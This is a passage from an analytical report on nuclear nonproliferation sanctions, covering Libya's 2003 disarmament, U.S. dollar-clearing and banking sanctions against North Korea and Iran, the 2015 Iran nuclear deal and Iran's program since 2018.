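| Renounced its weapons programs, December 2003, and began dismantling them | American travel ban lifted in February 2004; trade sanctions eased in April |
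| Completed the removal of its declared purchases from Khan, by September 2004 | Most remaining American sanctions lifted that month |
| Continued cooperation | Full diplomatic relations with the United States in May 2006; removal from the American terrorism list in June |

Libya also avoided new penalties for the violations it had confessed. The IAEA's board had to report them to the Security Council, but it did so for information only and commended Libya for correcting them (letter circulated by the UN Security Council, 2004).

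### Gaddafi's overthrow and the lesson others drew

Many Libyan officials regretted the deal well before 2011. Those Braut-Hegghammer interviewed felt cheated and humiliated, because the economic benefits had been small and other governments still treated Libya as a second-class member of international bodies. Libya had also wanted a security guarantee. The United States never gave one in writing, though Britain and Libya signed a joint letter in June 2006 promising not to use force against each other.

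In March 2011, as Gaddafi's troops advanced on rebels in Benghazi, the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. Britain and the United States took part in the bombing, which continued until rebels killed Gaddafi that October. The Belfer Center policy brief *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO was mainly trying to overthrow him, though this is disputed. The 2003 bargain barely came up in Washington. President Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried about the message to countries like Iran, but the discussion moved on.

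NATO intervened in response to the uprising, and its decision had nothing to do with weapons. Nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. But according to Saif al-Islam, one of his father's hardest considerations in deciding whether to disarm was the risk that Western governments might one day support a revolt, which they later did. A government considering a similar deal has good reason to care more about that outcome than about NATO's motives.

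It is less clear that keeping the program would have saved Gaddafi. Braut-Hegghammer argues that other states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a Libya with nuclear weapons. Given its record, though, Libya would probably not have had any by 2011, so Gaddafi mostly gave up a small chance of a deterrent.

Iranian and North Korean officials treated Libya as a warning against disarming. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* quotes Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, contrasting Libya's surrender with Iran's growing nuclear efforts. North Korea called the Libyan deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country." In 2016 its state news agency said that Saddam and Gaddafi had met "the fate of destruction" after giving up their nuclear programs.

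These statements show how the two governments defended their programs, but not that Libya's example changed their plans. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and Iran had begun enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent in 2010. Both had reason to cite Libya in public, whatever they thought in private. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death. It insisted on keeping thousands of centrifuges, perhaps because of what had happened in Libya, but it had refused to give up enrichment long before 2011.

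## Cutting access to banks and the dollar

Iraq could smuggle oil because neighboring governments let it through, but financial sanctions depend less on border officials. Buyers usually pay for oil in dollars, and most international dollar payments pass through banks in New York, where the American government can stop them. The United States used this power in 2005 against a small bank that served North Korea. It later threatened any foreign bank that did business with much of Iran's financial system, in any currency.

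### A dollar payment for oil

Suppose a South Korean refiner buys a million barrels of oil from a trader in Dubai for $70 million. Neither company is American, and the oil never comes near the United States. But the refiner's bank in Seoul keeps its dollars in a correspondent account at a New York bank (Bank A), and the trader's bank in Dubai keeps its dollars at another (Bank B). The payment takes five steps:

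1. The refiner tells the Seoul bank to pay, and the bank deducts $70 million from the refiner's account.
2. The Seoul bank sends Bank A a message asking it to pay the Dubai bank's account at Bank B.
3. Bank A deducts $70 million from the Seoul bank's correspondent account and pays Bank B through a clearing system, either the privately owned CHIPS or the Federal Reserve's Fedwire.
4. Bank B adds $70 million to the Dubai bank's correspondent account.
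5. The Dubai bank credits the trader.

Steps 3 and 4 take place in the United States, on the books of banks that must obey American law. The sanctions rules cover any transaction within or "transiting" the country, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*. If the trader is on the American sanctions list, Bank A has to freeze the money. The rules also forbid foreigners from causing an American bank to break them, so the Seoul bank may be committing an offense if it leaves the trader's name out of the message.

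Until November 2008, the United States exempted "U-turn" payments from its Iran sanctions. These were dollar payments that American banks handled for Iranian customers and that began and ended at foreign banks outside Iran. The Treasury then ended the exemption, citing Iran's nuclear and missile programs and its support for terrorism. After that, Iran could sell oil for dollars only by disguising the payment.

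### Why losing SWIFT is not the same as losing dollars

The message in step 2 usually travels over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that connects more than 11,000 banks and companies. SWIFT carries instructions but no money. A bank that loses SWIFT but keeps its correspondent accounts can still send instructions by telephone or email, though this is slow and prone to errors and fraud. Losing the correspondent accounts is usually worse, because even with SWIFT the bank has no bank to send instructions to.

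SWIFT has to follow EU law, though it has no authority to impose sanctions itself. In March 2012 the EU prohibited it from serving Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. Swift (2012) called the disconnection "extraordinary and unprecedented," and DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reported that it affected about 30 banks. The EU had already frozen these banks' assets, so the disconnection mainly made it harder for them to do business with banks outside Europe. Many regained access in January 2016, when the nuclear deal took effect.

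In November 2018 SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, this time without an EU order. SWIFT says it did this to protect "the stability and integrity of the wider global financial system." American pressure is a more likely reason, because the United States had just restored its sanctions on Iranian banks and its officials had warned that SWIFT could face penalties too.

### From asset freezes to threats against foreign banks

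An executive order of June 2005 lets the US government freeze the US property of anyone it finds to be helping spread weapons of mass destruction, and bars Americans from dealing with them. Few weapons buyers keep money in the United States, so the freeze matters mostly because it stops their dollar payments in New York and because many foreign banks check their own customers against the US list of those sanctioned.

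In August 2026, for example, the Treasury sanctioned Sweet Ocean Industrial, a Hong Kong company that it accused of buying laser equipment for an Iranian defense university. Four front companies had each sent Sweet Ocean and its partners only tens of thousands of dollars. Payments this small are easy to pass off as ordinary trade, so financial sanctions are probably better at reducing a government's oil income than at stopping it from buying a particular part.

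Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, lets the Treasury declare a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" without a trial. The Treasury can then require American banks to keep extra records on that bank or close its correspondent accounts. It must first propose a rule and invite comments, but the proposal alone can destroy a bank. ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, collapsed within two weeks of a February 2018 proposal in which the Treasury accused it of, among other things, handling payments connected to North Korea's missile trade.

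Congress went further in July 2010 with the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act. It required the Treasury to restrict or close the American accounts of foreign banks that knowingly handled significant business for sanctioned Iranian banks or for the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. This was a secondary sanction, because a German bank, for example, could lose its access to dollars over a payment in euros that never passed through the United States.

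In July 2012 the Treasury used the act for the first time, against China's Bank of Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank. Elaf cut its ties with the Iranian bank concerned and regained its access in 2013. Kunlun continued to handle Iranian payments.

A second law, signed on the last day of 2011, threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which collected much of the country's oil money. It allowed exceptions for countries that significantly reduced their purchases of Iranian oil. A third law, in August 2012, required those countries to hold their payments in local accounts, and Iran could use the money only for trade with the country that had paid it. Iran could therefore sell oil to India or South Korea but could not bring the money home.

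In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, often after removing their names from the payment messages. It agreed to pay almost $9 billion, and New York's banking regulator suspended part of the bank's dollar business for a year. Even if BNP had earned 1 percent on the payments, it would have made about $88 million, roughly a hundredth of the penalty.

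### Why a bank gives up a small market

Suppose a European bank earns $20 million a year from Iranian business and $2 billion a year from business that requires dollar payments. Keeping the Iranian customers makes sense only if they add less than a 1 percent chance per year of losing a year of dollar business, since 1 percent of $2 billion is $20 million. If the bank would be shut out for five years, it would lose $10 billion, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.2 percent. Compliance departments can't guarantee a risk that low when the customers may be front companies.

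So the bank drops all its Iranian customers, including those whose trade is legal. American law exempts most food and medicine, but that doesn't help an importer who can't find a bank to handle the payment. The Treasury also gains from being vague, because a bank that doesn't know exactly what is prohibited will avoid anything that might be.

The same calculation explains why Kunlun reacted so differently from most banks. A bank that earns $20 million from Iran and only $1 million from dollar business has little reason to leave Iran, and even less once the United States has closed its accounts.

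### Banco Delta Asia

Banco Delta Asia was a small, family-owned bank in Macau with eight branches. On September 15, 2005, the U.S. Treasury proposed to cut it off from the U.S. financial system under Section 311. The Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* accuses the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years, accepting counterfeit dollars and handling money from smuggled tobacco. The original charges did not involve nuclear weapons.

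Depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's authorities took over the bank and froze 50 North Korean accounts, which the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal* values at $24 million. American officials later put the total at about $25 million. Either amount was less than 1 percent of North Korea's yearly foreign trade.

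The reaction of other banks did far more damage. Banks across Asia closed North Korean accounts, although the Treasury had acted against only one bank and had not yet finalized its rule. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge of the case, described these as "independent determinations" that North Korean business was too risky (Levey, in *Prepared Remarks of Stuart Levey Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence*). They were independent in that no law required them, but each bank could see what had happened in Macau.

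The Treasury's announcement came at a very bad time for diplomacy. Four days later, on September 19, North Korea agreed in principle to abandon its nuclear weapons, in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. After a short round of talks in November, it refused to continue until it got its money back. It tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear device on October 9.

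McGlynn (2007), in *Banco Delta Asia, North Korea's Frozen Funds*, argues that the United States undermined the talks. This is a critic's account, and the bank's parent group supplied its Chinese translation, but the sequence of events supports at least part of the argument. The freeze gave North Korea a reason, or an excuse, to stay away from the talks for a year. North Korea had a device ready to test because of years of earlier plutonium and design work, not because of the freeze.

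North Korea returned to the talks in December 2006. On February 13, 2007, it agreed to shut down its plutonium reactor within 60 days, and the United States promised to resolve the dispute over the frozen accounts within 30. The freeze had given the Americans something to trade, but it had also led to a year without negotiations, during which North Korea carried out its nuclear test.

Returning the money took four months. On March 14 the Treasury made its rule against the bank final, which was expected to open the way for Macau to release the accounts (The Washington Times, 2007). Five days later Washington agreed to the release of the full amount (Zagaris, 2007, *U.S. Treasury Finalizes Rule Cutting Off Banco Delta Asia*). But North Korea wanted a bank transfer, to show that it could use the international financial system again. No commercial bank wanted to accept money from a bank that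 the United States had just cut off. The Bank of China refused, despite the Chinese government's interest in the talks. North Korea let the April deadline for its reactor pass.

In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York finally received the $25 million from Macau's monetary authority and passed it to Russia's central bank, which sent it to a small bank in Russia's far east where North Korea had an account. North Korea shut down the reactor in July. To get the money out of one Macau bank, the United States had to use its own central bank and reassure the Russians that they would not face penalties. The Macau bank's owner, Stanley Au, petitioned the Treasury to withdraw the rule, but the Treasury did not withdraw it until 2020.

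Financial pressure is therefore much easier to start than to stop. A bank leaves a small market because the profit isn't worth the risk, and it may not return when officials announce that the risk has gone. A government that gives up part of a weapons program in exchange for access to banks could receive much less access than it expected.

### The August 2026 measures against Iran

On August 24, 2026, the United States began a campaign against Iran called Operation Economic Outcast, a few weeks after a brief thaw in which it had licensed some Iranian oil sales. The Treasury sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and ships. It also added five sectors of Iran's economy to a 2020 executive order: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. The Treasury can now sanction anyone, anywhere, who operates in one of these sectors, and foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions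 for them can lose their American accounts.

*Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, concludes that the change did not fundamentally expand American powers and served mainly as a warning. It does make cases easier to bring. For example, the Treasury can now sanction a Malaysian company for servicing Iranian airliners without connecting the company to a sanctioned airline or a weapons program. Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, points out that earlier sanctions already covered shipping and that the Treasury had not defined "significant goods or services" for the new sectors.

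The Treasury then acted against several banks. On August 28 it proposed a Section 311 rule against the five branches of Egypt's Banque Misr in the United Arab Emirates. It estimated that they had processed $1.8 billion for 103 companies with possible links to Iran's hidden payment networks. In September it sanctioned a Turkish bank, and in October an Iraqi bank that Iranian companies had founded. On December 2 it proposed to cut off the Emirati branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited over another $775 million, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Moves to Cut UAE Branches of Pakistan-Based Bank* (2026).

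Banque Misr has not suffered as Banco Delta Asia did. Two days after the proposal, the Egyptian and Emirati central banks said the branches were operating normally, according to The National's *Banque Misr branches in Emirates 'conducting business as usual'* (2026). The Emirati central bank also ordered an urgent investigation of them. A state-owned bank backed by two central banks can survive a shock that would ruin a small private bank. The Treasury also limited the damage by leaving the Cairo head office and the bank's other foreign branches out of its proposal.

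None of these banks is Chinese, although China buys the vast majority of Iran's exported oil. In October the Treasury warned foreign banks that it could sanction them without notice (Israel National News, *US Treasury warns foreign banks*, 2026). Orrick sees the willingness to punish larger Chinese companies as the real test of the campaign. Cutting off one of China's biggest banks would also disrupt American trade and financial markets, and both governments know it, so the threat is most believable against banks that the United States could easily do without.

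### Ways around the dollar

Barter and local-currency payments avoid New York banks but limit what the seller can get in return. From 2012 India paid for part of its Iranian oil in rupees, which Iran could spend only on Indian goods such as rice. Gold is more flexible, and Turkey's gold exports to Iran jumped to about $6.5 billion in 2012 as Iran converted the lira it earned from natural gas. Congress closed that route the following year.

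Payment in yuan is more useful to Iran because it can buy machinery, electronics and much else from China. Small Chinese banks with no American business can handle the payments at little risk. But Iran also needs money outside China. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime's Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* describes how Golden Global, the Turkish bank sanctioned in September 2026, was set up to move oil revenue from China to Turkey, where money changers turned it into cash and gold. Each such conversion incurs a fee and involves another company that investigators could find.

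Iran also still uses dollars covertly. Its banks work through private "rahbar" companies, which manage networks of foreign shell companies that open ordinary accounts in places such as Dubai and Hong Kong. The Treasury identified nearly $15 billion of suspected activity by such networks between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Shalal (2026), in *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*. That is about $9 billion a year, after more than a decade of efforts to shut Iran out of the dollar system. Some of it may be innocent trade, and the Treasury has surely missed other payments.

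Cryptocurrency can move money without a correspondent bank. Iran's largest exchange, Nobitex, helped the central bank obtain hundreds of millions of dollars in stablecoins (digital tokens that usually track the dollar), according to Kurdistan24's *Washington Hits Iran's Crypto Sector with New Sanctions as Economic Fury Intensifies*. The Treasury also says that one shipping broker has handled more than $100 million in cryptocurrency for Iranian oil sales since 2023. These sums are useful but small compared with Iran's oil income. Most transfers leave a public record, and the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze those coins. North Korea steals much of its cryptocurrency, and it faces the same risk of being traced or frozen when it tries to spend it.

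Alternative payment networks have a mixed record. Iran has built its own messaging system, partly to connect with Bank of Kunlun, but it still needs foreign banks that are willing to use it. In 2019, Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, so that European firms could trade with Iran without moving money into or out of the country. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. The governments had solved the payment problem, but European exporters still feared losing access to the American market.

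### Does overuse drive countries away from the dollar?

In 2016 Jacob Lew, then US Treasury secretary, warned that countries would look for alternatives if the United States used its financial power too freely. The warning gained force in 2022, when Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Russia and China now settle nearly all their trade with each other in rubles and yuan.

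The worldwide figures have changed much less. The table combines data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), SWIFT and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

| Measure | Dollar | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of official currency reserves, third quarter of 2025 (IMF) | about 57% | about 2% |
| Share of SWIFT payments by value, 2025 | about half | about 3% |
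| Share of currency trades with it on one side, April 2025 (BIS) | 89% | 8.5% |

The dollar's share of reserves has fallen from about 71 percent in 1999, but it was already down to about 62 percent in 2010, before the harshest sanctions on Iran and Russia. Much of the money went into the currencies of countries such as Australia, Canada and South Korea. These countries often join American sanctions, so holding their currencies offers little protection.

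These figures understate the change somewhat. The reserve data leave out gold, which central banks have bought heavily since 2022. With gold included, the dollar's share was about 46 percent at the end of 2024, though part of the difference is due to a rising gold price. SWIFT's data also miss many payments that run through China's clearing system, CIPS. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, about 43 percent more than the year before, but the dollar clearing system CHIPS handles about as much in under three weeks.

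So far sanctions have pushed their targets away from the dollar, and perhaps some governments that fear being next, but not the rest of the world. For a sanctions campaign, the dollar's share of payments worldwide matters less than which currency the target's main trading partner pays in. The yuan accounts for 3 percent of SWIFT payments, far too little to replace the dollar in world trade, but Iran only needs to be able to sell its oil to China in yuan.

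## Pressure followed by a nuclear deal: Iran, 2006 to 2018

Iran had been enriching uranium against the orders of the UN Security Council for more than five years when the United States and the EU used their financial powers against its oil trade in 2012. In 2015 Iran agreed to give up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and two-thirds of its centrifuges in return for sanctions relief. The deal let Iran keep enriching uranium, which the United States had refused to accept until 2013. People still disagree about whether the sanctions or the change in the American position made the deal possible.

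### A program that grew under sanctions

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran suspended enrichment the following year while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. In August 2005 the three governments offered it reactor fuel and trade benefits if it stopped making its own nuclear fuel. Iran refused, and enriched its first uranium at Natanz in early 2006. That July the Security Council ordered it to stop.

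The table shows each year's new sanctions beside the state of the program. The figures come from Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* (2025), a chronology based largely on IAEA reports, and mostly describe the autumn of each year. The weights are for all the uranium hexafluoride gas that Natanz's main plant had produced by then. The gas is about two-thirds uranium.

| Year | New sanctions | Centrifuges enriching at Natanz | Low-enriched uranium produced so far | Highest enrichment |
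|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Resolution 1737: ban on nuclear and missile supplies, first asset freezes | 328 | – | about 5% |
| 2007 | Resolution 1747: arms embargo, more asset freezes | 2,952 | 75 kg | under 5% |
| 2008 | Resolution 1803: wider technology ban, cargo checks | 3,280 (May) | 839 kg | under 5% |
| 2009 | None from the Council | 3,936 | 1,808 kg | under 5% |
| 2010 | Resolution 1929: ban on most heavy weapons; US, EU and Asian measures against banks and energy | 4,816 | 3,135 kg | nearly 20% |
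| 2011 | More EU asset freezes; US law against Iran's central bank | 6,208 | 4,871 kg | nearly 20% |
| 2012 | EU oil embargo; US pressure on other oil buyers; SWIFT cutoff | about 9,000 | 7,451 kg | nearly 20% |

By November 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, including 2,784 in a plant dug into a mountain at Fordow, which Western governments had exposed in 2009. Many were idle. At Natanz, only 52 of the 90 groups of older machines were enriching uranium, and none of the 1,008 newer machines were.

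Sanctions did not stop the program, but they may have slowed it. Iran had designed Natanz for more than 50,000 centrifuges but had installed less than a third of them after a decade. It smuggled in some parts, reportedly including more than 100 Swiss pressure sensors in 2009, and opened its own carbon fiber plant in 2011. Sabotage and technical trouble also contributed to the delay. The number of centrifuges running at Natanz fell by a fifth in the second half of 2009, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad later admitted that "a cyberbug" had caused problems.

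One attempt to withhold supplies gave Iran a reason to enrich further, much as the American fuel cutoff had done in South Africa. A research reactor in Tehran needed fuel enriched to nearly 20 percent. In October 2009 Iran agreed in principle to send low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for this fuel, but the arrangement fell through, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to that level itself. In May it agreed to a similar exchange with Brazil and Turkey, but the Security Council went ahead with Resolution 1929 the next month.

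American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on the weapon itself in 2003. If so, that decision came three years before the first UN sanctions.

### What the oil sanctions cost Iran

The EU stopped buying Iranian oil on July 1, 2012, and barred European companies from insuring tankers that carried it. American threats against foreign banks led other buyers to cut their purchases. Iran's crude exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million at the end of 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2015).

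The IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2014 Article IV Consultation* (2014) reports that oil earnings fell by more than half, a loss equal to about 15 percent of the economy. Output shrank by almost 6 percent in the Iranian year that began in March 2012. The rial lost about 80 percent of its value on the parallel market, and inflation reached 45 percent in July 2013.

Iran's own policies caused part of this damage. In December 2010 the government cut subsidies on energy and food. Within a year inflation rose from about 13 to 22 percent, and growth outside the oil sector slowed from about 7.5 to 2 percent. So 9 percentage points of the total 32-point rise in inflation came before the oil sanctions. The central bank was also creating money to pay for a huge housing program, which would have raised prices even without sanctions. The collapse in oil exports is much easier to attribute to sanctions.

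Estimates of the sanctions' total cost depend on what researchers compare Iran with. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (Laudati and Pesaran, 2021) describes a 2017 study by Gharehgozli that combined data from 13 other countries to estimate how large Iran's economy would have been without the sanctions of 2011 to 2014. The actual economy was as much as 17 percent smaller. But the comparison starts just after the subsidy cuts, so the estimate probably includes some of the effects of those cuts too.

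Laudati and Pesaran instead measured the intensity of sanctions from daily newspaper coverage between 1989 and 2020. They estimate that Iran's economy would have grown by 4 to 5 percent a year without sanctions, compared with the actual 3 percent. Their method cannot distinguish the direct effects of sanctions from the effects of the corruption and bad policy that sanctions encouraged, and it leaves most of the variation in growth unexplained.

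### Secret talks and an election

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reportedly authorized secret talks with the United States in November 2011, shortly before Washington and the EU adopted the oil sanctions. American and Iranian officials first met in Oman in July 2012. In March 2013 Deputy Secretary of State William Burns reportedly told the Iranians there that President Obama would accept limited enrichment in Iran as part of a final agreement. Until then, the United States and its partners had demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and in 2006 Washington had made suspension a condition for joining talks with Iran.

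The message did not produce an immediate deal, and a round of the official talks in Kazakhstan failed in April. *Iran Sanctions* (Katzman 2013), a report for the US Congress published that spring, found that the economic harm had not yet forced Iran's leaders to compromise, and that its strategic effects might be fading as Iran adjusted.

On June 14 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end the country's isolation and improve its economy. Rouhani had led the nuclear negotiations during the suspension of 2003. Khamenei still had the final say, but the new government wanted relief from the sanctions.

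On November 24, 2013, Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Iran Primer's *Geneva Deal I* reproduces the text and a White House summary. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, dilute or convert its 20 percent stockpile, install no more centrifuges and let inspectors into its enrichment plants daily. It also promised not to fuel a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

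In return, Iran received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion over six months, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money. The oil sanctions stayed in place, and the White House expected them to reduce Iran's earnings over those six months by about $30 billion from 2011 levels.

The uranium enriched to 20 percent was the most urgent problem because it needed little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. In May 2013 Iran had 182 kilograms of it as gas, and a bomb would have required 240 to 250 kilograms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*. By July 2014 Iran had 0.6 kilograms left as gas. The parties extended the interim deal twice while they negotiated a permanent one.

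### Sanctions or the concession on enrichment?

Those who credit sanctions can point out that Iran had refused limits on its nuclear program for years, and accepted them after losing more than half its oil income and electing a president, Hassan Rouhani, who promised sanctions relief. Millar and colleagues argue that sanctions worked because so many countries joined in and because the offer to lift them matched what Rouhani's government wanted.

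The other reading emphasizes the American concession on enrichment. Iran had rejected earlier offers that required it to stop enriching, both before and after the sanctions became severe. Under the interim deal, a final agreement was to include "a mutually defined enrichment program." Alexander predicted in December 2012 that the sanctions would probably fail unless American policy changed. The United States changed its policy on enrichment three months later.

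Made-up numbers show how both readings could be right. Suppose Iran's leaders would have counted ending all enrichment as a $100 billion loss and limiting it as a $30 billion loss. Suppose also that sanctions relief was worth $10 billion to them before 2012 and $50 billion afterward. They would then have refused to end enrichment at either time, and would have agreed to limits only under the heavier sanctions after 2012.

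The evidence that the concession was needed is stronger than the evidence that the oil sanctions were. Heavy sanctions combined with the old demand failed, although they had less than a year to work. Nobody offered to allow limited enrichment under the lighter sanctions of 2006 to 2011, so it is impossible to know whether Iran would have accepted. If it would have, the years of pressure achieved little, and the number of centrifuges grew from a few hundred to 19,000 in the meantime. Still, relief from the oil and banking sanctions was most of what the other governments had to offer in 2013, and without those sanctions they would have had to offer something else.

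### The 2015 agreement

The parties signed off on the final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on July 14, 2015. Its main limits were temporary:

| Subject | Before the deals | Under the 2015 agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | about 19,000 installed | 6,104 older machines, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
| Enriched uranium | more than 11,000 kg | 300 kg, as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
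| Highest enrichment | nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Fordow | enriching to nearly 20% | no enrichment | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | under construction | core filled with concrete, reactor to be redesigned | no reprocessing for 15 years |
| Time to make material for one bomb (US estimate) | two to three months | at least a year | about 10 years |

The last row follows mostly from the first two. By common estimates, one centrifuge of Iran's oldest type would need roughly 5,500 years to turn natural uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. With 5,060 of them, Iran would have needed about 13 months. A large stock of reactor-grade uranium would have shortened this greatly, because most of the enrichment work was already done, so shipping the stock to Russia mattered as much as removing the centrifuges. Iran kept the surplus machines in storage under IAEA monitoring and could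 have reinstalled them, but inspectors would have noticed.

Inspectors could monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and its production of key centrifuge parts for 20. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed secret supplies of uranium and centrifuge parts. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the parties could, by majority vote, order it to open the site. The process could take up to 24 days.

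Iran had to act before it received most of the relief. On January 16, 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, the EU lifted its oil and banking sanctions, the United States suspended most of its secondary sanctions, and the earlier UN resolutions lapsed. Most American companies still could not trade with Iran.

### How snapback worked

The Security Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231, which included the snapback procedure. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, so the negotiators reversed the effect of the veto. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of a serious violation. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions alone. The procedure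 was due to expire in October 2025.

The United States could use its veto to withhold relief from Iraq indefinitely. Snapback allowed Iran to receive relief first, while the Western governments kept the power to cancel it. But snapback restored either all the old resolutions or none, so it was poorly suited to punishing a small violation. Iran had also declared that it would treat the resolutions' return as grounds to stop complying. Iran had no equivalent power if the promised trade did not arrive. It could complain to the commission, but its only real leverage was to exceed the limits.

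### What critics objected to

The most serious objection to the deal was that its limits would expire. In 2016 the Associated Press obtained Iran's plan to install 2,500 to 3,500 advanced centrifuges between 2027 and 2029, each up to five times as efficient as the old ones. With sanctions lifted, Iran could legally have had up to about three and a half times the capacity of its 5,060 older machines.

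Supporters replied that the limits on stockpiles and enrichment levels would last until 2031, some inspections would last longer, and Iran's promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build a bomb had no end date. A delay of 10 to 15 years also left time for a follow-on deal or a different government. This is a good answer if the alternative was the program of 2013, which was growing without limits. It is weaker if a few more years of sanctions would have won longer limits, but Katzman's finding that Iran was adjusting to the sanctions gives some reason to doubt that.

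Critics also objected that the deal left out missiles. Resolution 1929 had forbidden Iran to launch ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, but Resolution 2231 only called on it not to, for up to eight years. Supporters answered that Iran would have demanded something in return for missile limits, probably looser limits on its nuclear program, and that missiles are much less dangerous without nuclear warheads. The United States kept its own missile sanctions, though these had not stopped the missile program.

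A third complaint concerned Iran's past. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003 and continued some of the work until 2009. Its board then closed the investigation, although Iran had never fully admitted to the effort. In April 2018 Israel announced that it had taken more than 100,000 documents about the effort from a warehouse in Tehran. Keeping these records cast doubt on whether Iran had permanently decided against building a bomb, but it did not show that Iran was breaking the deal's limits.

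### Compliance and relief up to 2018

Iran largely kept to the deal. The IAEA reported through May 2018 that Iran had no more than 5,060 working centrifuges and was below the limit of 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium, not counting the fluorine. In November 2016, Iran slightly exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which the Arak reactor was designed to use, but it shipped 11 tonnes to Oman within a month.

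The parties also agreed to some exemptions. In February 2017 Iran's official stock was 101.7 kilograms of uranium, which excluded 99.9 kilograms stuck in the pipes of a processing plant. Counting that material would have brought the total to 201.6 kilograms, just under the limit.

Sanctions relief helped the oil sector far more than the rest of the economy. According to the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018), crude exports rose from 1.4 million barrels a day in 2015/16 to about 2.5 million in 2017/18, the same as in 2011. The economy grew by 12.5 percent in 2016/17, with the oil sector growing by 61.6 percent and everything else by 3.3 percent. Unemployment still rose that year, from 11.0 to 12.4 percent.

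Foreign investment arrived more slowly than the Iranians had hoped, and most large foreign banks stayed away, as they had from North Korea after the Macau case. Iran's weak banks and the remaining American sanctions discouraged them. In late 2017 protests broke out in several cities, when incomes were still about the same as a decade earlier. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on May 8, 2018, while Iran was still within its main nuclear limits.

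## Pressure without a settlement: Iran since 2018

When President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal in May 2018, he predicted that Iran would come back to negotiate a new one. Two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, including that Iran stop all enrichment, end its work on nuclear-capable missiles and stop supporting armed groups across the Middle East. President Obama had dropped the enrichment demand in 2013 to get an agreement. More than eight years after the withdrawal, Iran still hasn't agreed to stop enrichment, despite sanctions, two bombing campaigns and a naval blockade.

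### Oil exports and enrichment after the withdrawal

The United States restored its oil sanctions in November 2018 but exempted eight buyers for the first six months. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand by 2020, though estimates vary because tankers carrying Iranian oil often hide their routes. Exports then recovered to nearly 1.9 million barrels a day by March 2026, according to figures from the tracking firm Vortexa in Gulf News' *Iran oil exports collapse*. Boot notes in *Coercing Iran* that about 90 percent went to China. Many of the buyers were small independent refiners, which liked the discount on Iranian oil and had little American business to lose.

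Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year after the withdrawal, while European governments tried to keep some trade going. It began to exceed the limits in July 2019. By May 2025 it had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Faces 'Snapback' of Sanctions over its Nuclear Program*.

| Period | Oil exports | Nuclear program |
|---|---|---|
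| 2017–18 | about 2.5 million barrels a day | within the deal's limits, enrichment up to 3.67% |
| 2019–20 | down to a few hundred thousand | over the limits from July 2019, enrichment to about 4.5% |
| 2021 | starting to recover | 20% from January, 60% from April |
| May 2025 | well over 1 million, mostly to China | 408.6 kg at 60%, and 9,247.6 kg of enriched uranium in all |

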